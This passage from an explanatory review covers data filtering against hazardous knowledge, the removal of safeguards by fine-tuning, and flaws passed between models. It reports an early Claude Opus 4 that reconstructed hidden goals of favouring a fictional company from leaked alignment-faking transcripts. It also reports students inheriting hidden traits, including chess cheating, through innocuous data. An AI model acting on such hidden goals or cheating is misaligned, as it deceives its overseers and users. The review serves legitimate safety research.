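| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's margin above chance when the options were hidden, and about half when they were shown. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. Elsewhere the paper reports 52% for the unfiltered model on the same test, so the higher average is not evidence that filtering helps. With one training run per filter, we can conclude only that any loss of general ability was small.

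The post-hoc method, circuit breaking, trains a low-rank correction that leaves the representations of harmless text unchanged but makes those of hazardous text orthogonal to the originals. It did slightly better than filtering when the options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden, and it also did little damage to general ability. A developer who tested only the finished models would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

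O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This is probably the study's most important result for transfer learning, because somebody adapting a model to answer customers' questions could undo circuit breaking without meaning to. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with post-hoc safeguards.

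O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the network. If so, more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper and restore the old ability. A model trained on filtered data has much less of that ability to restore.

Filtering did not stop models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, while circuit breaking made them worse at this. The two methods worked best together, although no combination withstood every attack.

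The researchers also tried adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false statements. Adding these papers did not improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions testing hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, the margin above chance fell by a third. The team found no significant drop on tests of science, mathematics, code or prose.

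The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to remove, so we can't infer from this result how well the same filter would work on a stronger model. The team did not test whether the reduction persists after fine-tuning.

The team tried six ways of detecting hazardous text and tested most of them on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. A model pretrained on the resulting data was slightly *more* accurate on hazardous questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data, although the small model filtered well on its own. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A classifier's score on test documents is therefore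 a poor substitute for pretraining a model on the filtered text and testing that model.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A 1,000-token biography of a sea captain might have 60 tokens on how he treated scurvy. A developer filtering whole documents to remove medical knowledge has to keep those 60 tokens or lose the other 940. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical tokens. A classifier labelled 18% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so a document filter also lets a lot of medical text through.

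Labelling single tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford started from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. They had one language model describe what each direction responds to and another pick out the medical descriptions, which left 600 directions. A token counts as medical if at least two of these directions respond unusually strongly to it. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any medical direction at all, so it covers the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

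Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would also take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

They tried two ways of using the labels. Masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but ignores the model's errors in predicting them. Removal ignores those errors too, and replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model never reads them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents when both reduced medical knowledge by the same amount.

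To see how this changes with scale, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, document filtering slowed learning of medical text by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of over 7,000. A model trained for 7,000 hours with token removal could predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour on the same hardware. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

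The exact figure of 7,000 for the slowdown is uncertain because it may come from extending the trend beyond the trained models. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest unfiltered model used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The exam results are easier to interpret than loss on medical text, which token filtering interferes with most directly. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

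Filtering needs to start early to work well. When Rathi and Radford delayed it until 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

### Training against the removed text

After filtering, the removed documents normally go unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them as negative examples. They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

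ordinary step: new weights = weights − η × ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: new weights = weights + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and c sets the strength of the suppression. The ordinary step makes the kept text more probable, and the suppression step makes medical text less probable. DETER therefore adds suppression to filtering and doesn't replace it. In a test on the smallest model, suppression without filtering also had some effect, but the combination did less damage for the same durability.

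The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Changes in loss are relative to a model trained on unfiltered data, and a higher loss on questions means that the model gives the correct answers a lower probability. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's representations of medical text towards a random vector. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the model whose training documents had already been filtered.

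| Method | Loss, general text | Loss, biology questions | Loss, medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone, compared with three times for the smallest model, and it reduced the model's knowledge of biology only slightly more. RMU initially reduced the model's medical knowledge the most, but fine-tuning reversed this almost as quickly as it reversed the effect of filtering.

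Still, the numbers in the last column are tiny. 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel, and a model can't learn much medicine from that. It more likely picks up the style and vocabulary of research papers, which the unfiltered model, trained on web pages, hadn't specialised in either. Recovery on this measure therefore doesn't mean the medical knowledge is back.

DETER's advantage was smaller on medical questions, which should be a better test of knowledge. By the end of the longest fine-tuning runs, the DETER model was still worse at these questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, and they caution that the trend may not continue in larger models or other fields.

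### Durable, but cheap to reverse

The studies differ on how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering lasted more than ten times as long. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as the unlearning method RMU, while token removal took 13 times as much. The choice of measure may explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues tested models' answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, which a model can lower partly by learning their style. The studies also used models of different sizes and different unlearning methods.

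A result from October 2026 seems to contradict both. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins while barely affecting their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But restoring the lost performance took only $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model (3 billion parameters) and less for smaller ones.

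The conflict mostly disappears once we separate relative durability from absolute cost. Filtering can last ten times as long under retraining as the alternatives and still be cheap to reverse, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost only about $50 each.

Neither price includes obtaining suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the real obstacle. The research datasets they relied on and the accompanying tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering may also leave more knowledge in a model than its answers suggest. Scale AI reports that knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of biology models trained on filtered data.

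### Which flaws behave like knowledge

Most flaws in a corpus, such as watermarks that a model learns to rely on, are unlikely to be restored on purpose, so resistance to deliberate attack matters much less for them than what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well in ordinary fine-tuning, but the text used had little to do with the removed subject. Fine-tuning data often contain the same bias as the corpus. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on skewed biographies puts the bias back without meaning to. Steed and colleagues' occupation classifiers learned nearly the same bias whether they started from random or pretrained weights, so a cleaner pretraining corpus would probably not have reduced it much.

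O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works equally well on everything. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. To test this, they compared two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them pretrained on text filtered for harmful content. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models better.

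This supports the distinction, but the evidence is one comparison between two small models. The distinction also isn't sharp. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, their models chose bad actions less often, which looks like a change in propensity, although adding good examples worked better.

Knowledge is also an easier target for filtering than toxicity, as an experiment on refusals shows. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical content only has to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't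 work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

By this reasoning, a scanning error such as "vegetative electron microscopy" should behave like knowledge. The phrase is precise, it comes from few documents, and a model not trained on it is very unlikely to produce it. Token filtering suits it particularly well because a developer can mask the phrase and keep the rest of the article, even one about the mistake. A leaked account number is similar.

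Stereotypes are much harder to mask than knowledge. In "the nurse picked up her bag", the only token to mask is "her". Masking it wherever it follows an occupation would weaken the association, but the model would also learn less about how pronouns work, and the same association would remain in sentences about what nurses wear or how much they earn. Similarly, a developer can paint over a watermark in an image, but painting over the pond behind every duck would change what the picture shows. None of these experiments tested such cases, so the argument for filtering out a stereotype needs other evidence.

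### Comparing the options

| | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance* | Token labels and a small classifier | Filtering plus about 2% more training steps | A short extra training run |
| Must the developer know the flaw before training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Side effects | Loses harmless parts of flagged documents | Some loss in neighbouring fields | Some loss in neighbouring fields | Some loss in neighbouring fields |
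| After unrelated fine-tuning | Lasted | Not tested | Not tested | Circuit breaking quickly failed |
| After fine-tuning on the removed subject | Recovers | Recovers more slowly | Slowest to recover in DETER's main test | Recovers quickly |
| Who can do it | Developer of the source model | Developer of the source model | Developer of the source model | Anyone with the weights |

Filtering is cheap only if the developer knows about the flaw before pretraining. One pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, or roughly $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The computing for filtering would cost less than 1% of that, about $500. If the developer discovers the flaw a month after release, filtering requires repeating the pretraining run for another $62,000, and this was a small model by current standards. Starting to filter partway through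 a run saves money but gives up much of the benefit.

Unlearning is therefore often the only quick response to a flaw found late. How well it works depends on who controls the weights. EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the study, that suppressing knowledge after training is only plausibly effective when people have to use the model through an interface that its developer monitors. A company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning, watch for signs of the flaw in use, and filter the corpus before training its next model. If the weights are public, other people may undo the repair by fine-tuning the model, even unintentionally.

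Someone who downloads a pretrained model can't filter the corpus it was trained on. They can still try unlearning or concept erasure, but the result with Wikipedia articles is a good reason to test for the flaw after fine-tuning as well as before. If they have a single task and know which shortcut to worry about, choosing fine-tuning data carefully is probably a better use of their time.

Developers can also restore filtered knowledge later. Most of filtering's effect comes from the early part of training, so Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and train a second copy on the removed material for trusted users. A hospital could then have a model that knows medicine, and the developer wouldn't have to pretrain twice.

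## Flaws passed on through text written by other models

A clean corpus doesn't stay clean, because language models now write some of the text that later models train on. If a model has a habit, such as overusing a phrase, the habit appears in the answers that people publish on the web or that its developer saves as fine-tuning examples. The next model trains on that text, learns the habit as it would any other pattern, and produces more text that contains it.

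Whether the habit grows depends on how much of the model's text goes back into training and on what developers select for. In a simplified form,

next rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × k × current rate

where a is the share of training text that the previous model wrote, and k is how much selection multiplies the habit in the reused text. Suppose people use a phrase once per 10,000 words. If a is 0.25 and k is 2, the rate rises to 1.5 and stays there. If a is 0.6, the rate grows with every generation, because a × k is above 1. A developer's own fine-tuning data can easily have higher values of both than the web does.

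### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a loop inside one company. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. While investigating, OpenAI found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The team checked those words only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them.

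The increase was larger in GPT-5.4, and this time the team found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

The setting's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To explain the rest, the team looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training favours the highest-reward outputs. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with those words.

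That reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on. But as creature words became more common with the setting on, they increased by nearly the same proportion with it off. The same weights produce the answers in every setting, so training can't easily confine a habit to one of them. According to OpenAI, reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data can then strengthen such a habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

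The flaw therefore began in post-training, with a reward that OpenAI designed, and filtering Common Crawl more carefully would not have prevented it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning these creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back.

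OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reused examples and how much from the reward. Training a copy of the model without those examples would separate the two effects.

### Published transcripts that came back

Text written by one model can also reach a later model through public data. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that an early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's safety research. In those experiments, researchers had told a model that Jones Foods was involved in its training and wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. About 150,000 of the resulting transcripts were public and ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining corpus, without the instructions that explained the fiction.

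The model learned to supply the missing instructions itself. In one test, a user asked the model how it was and started the model's reply with the tag that the experiments had used for private reasoning. The model then listed goals such as putting the interests of Jones Foods first.

To repair this, Anthropic trained the model on the paper's prompts, with responses based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most but not all of the problem. Small experiments suggested that the transcripts had not changed the model's behaviour more broadly. Even so, Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that research for Claude Opus 4, much as a benchmark becomes unreliable once it leaks.

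### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Goblins and Jones Foods are easy to find with a text search once somebody suspects them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's text that has no visible connection to the trait. A text search finds nothing in that case.

In the basic experiment, the researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't a correctly formatted list, then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the rest. They also train a control student on numbers from a copy with no instruction about owls. When the researchers ask both students for their favourite animal, the first student names owls more often.

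*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a replication with three open models, which used 10,000 examples per student and added politicians to the animals. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. But results varied a lot. For a few animals, students named the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

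A small example shows how numbers can carry a preference. Suppose a model has two weights. The first sets how much it likes owls, and on number tasks its output is

0.5 × first weight + second weight

Training the teacher to prefer owls adds 2 to its first weight, which also raises its output on number tasks by 1. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights then trains to match that output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student's first weight rises by 0.4 and its second by 0.8. The student therefore gains a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls after training only on number tasks.

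In a model with different starting weights, the first weight might lower the number output instead of raising it. Learning the same numbers would then weaken that model's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues' theory therefore assumes that teacher and student share a starting model. In their experiments, the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases.

Real models seem to work in a roughly similar way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its representations in one main direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's representations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. A direction taken from one model, OLMo, did not help predict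 the numbers from another, Qwen.

### When the effect appears

A shared starting model is very helpful but not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes training many students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in controlled ways. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median percentage-point increase among the students that did. "Data" means the order of the training data for the Pythia models and the corpus itself for the OLMo models.

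| Teacher and student | Pythia, share of runs | Pythia, median increase | OLMo, share of runs | OLMo, median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it got worse at ordinary language, so these figures may overstate what would happen in practice. However, many developers train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage.

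Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt (the original model's rate was 8.9%). Tang and colleagues did get transfer under full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model that had not been instruction-tuned. The learning rate may also matter, since they needed a much higher one with plain gradient descent. Developers therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent the effect.

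Models can pass on skills and behaviors in this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A student trained on the answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. In another experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the student and teacher started from the same model.

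### Why content filters miss it

A content filter checks each document for flaws, but here no individual document has any. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred pandas from those generated by the control. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The trait may still leave a trace in the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's outputs with a random one, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A difference too small to see in one sequence can be obvious across 10,000 sequences. But to notice it, a developer needs a comparison set from the same model without the trait, and a developer who has that model could use it to write the data instead.

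This risk is probably greatest within a company, where developers often use one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base. Any hidden signal should be much weaker in web text, which comes from many models with different biases.

### Model collapse

Subliminal learning passes on a particular trait, while model collapse is a more general decline. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost information about the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts.

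Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word appears on one page in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 pages for the next to train on. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages contains the word. If that happens, the word is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it.

In the experiment, each model's text replaced the earlier data, but on the web, new pages are mostly added to the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested both cases and found that collapse did not occur when the synthetic text accumulated alongside the original data.

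The arithmetic is simple for a linear model. Say that each generation's data has random errors that would add 1 to the variance of the model's estimates. If new data replace the old, the variance is 100 after 100 generations. If they accumulate in equal amounts, generation i's data are only 1/i of the corpus when the model first trains on them, so their errors add only 1/i² to the variance. The total is

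1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. The first 1 comes from the real data, so endless generations of synthetic data add at most 65%.

Later theory is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small share of synthetic data does lasting harm when datasets become very large. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without shrinking to zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature and argues that several of the most prominent scenarios are easy to avoid.

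The largest experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters a lot. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, when a third of the data was web pages rephrased by a model, training reached the same loss five to ten times faster than on web text alone. But models trained only on textbook-style text, which a model wrote from scratch using keywords or outlines from the web, did notably worse than those trained on web text. A two-thirds share of textbook-style text was also harmful, while a one-third share became slightly helpful after about 20 billion tokens.

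A rephrased page keeps the facts and much of the variety of the original, while a textbook written from a few keywords contains mostly what the model already tends to write. Rephrasing may also have helped by tidying the text, since the web pages in the comparison were unfiltered. The comparison covered only one generation, so it can't show what would happen after ten.

### How much of the web models have written

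*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about eight percentage points a year. It was higher for pages only in English (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%), and higher on .com domains (29.5%) than on .edu and .gov domains (about 6%).

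The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams took pages from Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English pages.

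Part of the gap comes from how they handled the detectors' errors. The share of pages that a detector flags is

share written by AI × detection rate + share written by people × false alarm rate

Visokay and colleagues estimated the rates of false alarms and missed AI-written pages and corrected for both, while Pew reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. In Pew's samples from 2021, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, nearly all of which must have been false alarms. At that false alarm rate, a flagged share of 10% would be consistent with a true share of 32.8% only if the detector missed over 70% of AI-written pages. That miss rate seems too high, so the studies probably also differ in what they count. Visokay and colleagues included edited pages and left out very short ones, which may explain some of the difference.

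Models' habits of style are spreading along with the text they write. Pew found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. Models trained on these pages will probably pick up both habits.

Ordinary filters won't reliably remove machine-written text, and may even favour it, since quality classifiers gave pages higher scores after a language model rewrote them. Even nonsense can get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of randomly generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 of them in two crawls, and one had reached FineWeb. That page contained phrases like "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5%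 confidence.

The effect of all this on pretraining is still uncertain. Mohri and colleagues expect the AI-written share of Common Crawl to increase, but think it unclear whether this will be harmful. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a quarter of a corpus could be machine-written without much damage, but they tested text that one model had produced from a broad sample of web pages. Thousands of nearly identical marketing pages could have a very different effect.

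### Records, detectors and old crawls

Inside a company, the best protection is a record of which model wrote each training example, what instructions it was given, and what rewards it was trained with. With this record, a developer in OpenAI's position could remove every example from the affected training runs, including those with a verbal habit that nobody had noticed yet. A word filter catches only the creature names on its list, and it also deletes legitimate mentions of frogs. Removing whole runs loses more good examples, but those are usually easy to regenerate.

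Records are even more important for subliminal learning, because the examples look normal. But records help only if the developer also tests the teacher for unwanted traits, and even that may not be enough. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

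Keeping track of model-written text on the web depends on cooperation. Anthropic now adds canary strings (distinctive machine-readable markers) to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. This takes almost no effort and almost never flags other text by mistake. But it fails if somebody reposts part of a transcript without the string, or if a developer doesn't search for it.

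A developer can use a detector to find machine-written text that isn't labelled. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Removing the flagged pages takes out 192 machine-written pages and 15 human-written ones, reducing the machine-written share from 24% to 6%. The errors won't be evenly spread, though. On a multilingual benchmark, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. A detector also can't distinguish useful machine-written pages from harmful ones, and some developers add synthetic text on purpose, such as rewritten versions of harmful pages or stories about well-behaved AI.

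Old crawls don't need a detector, because models had written almost nothing on the web before 2022. There is plenty of this text, since Mohri and colleagues' huge collection dates from before 2023. However, it contains nothing about later events or newer software, and it still has all the flaws that people and scanners introduced, including "vegetative electron microscopy". The research on model collapse suggests keeping old crawls permanently in the mixture and adding recent pages to them, preferably from sources where the machine-written share is low. Government and university sites qualify for now, but a corpus that relied on them for all its recent text would under-represent how most other people write.
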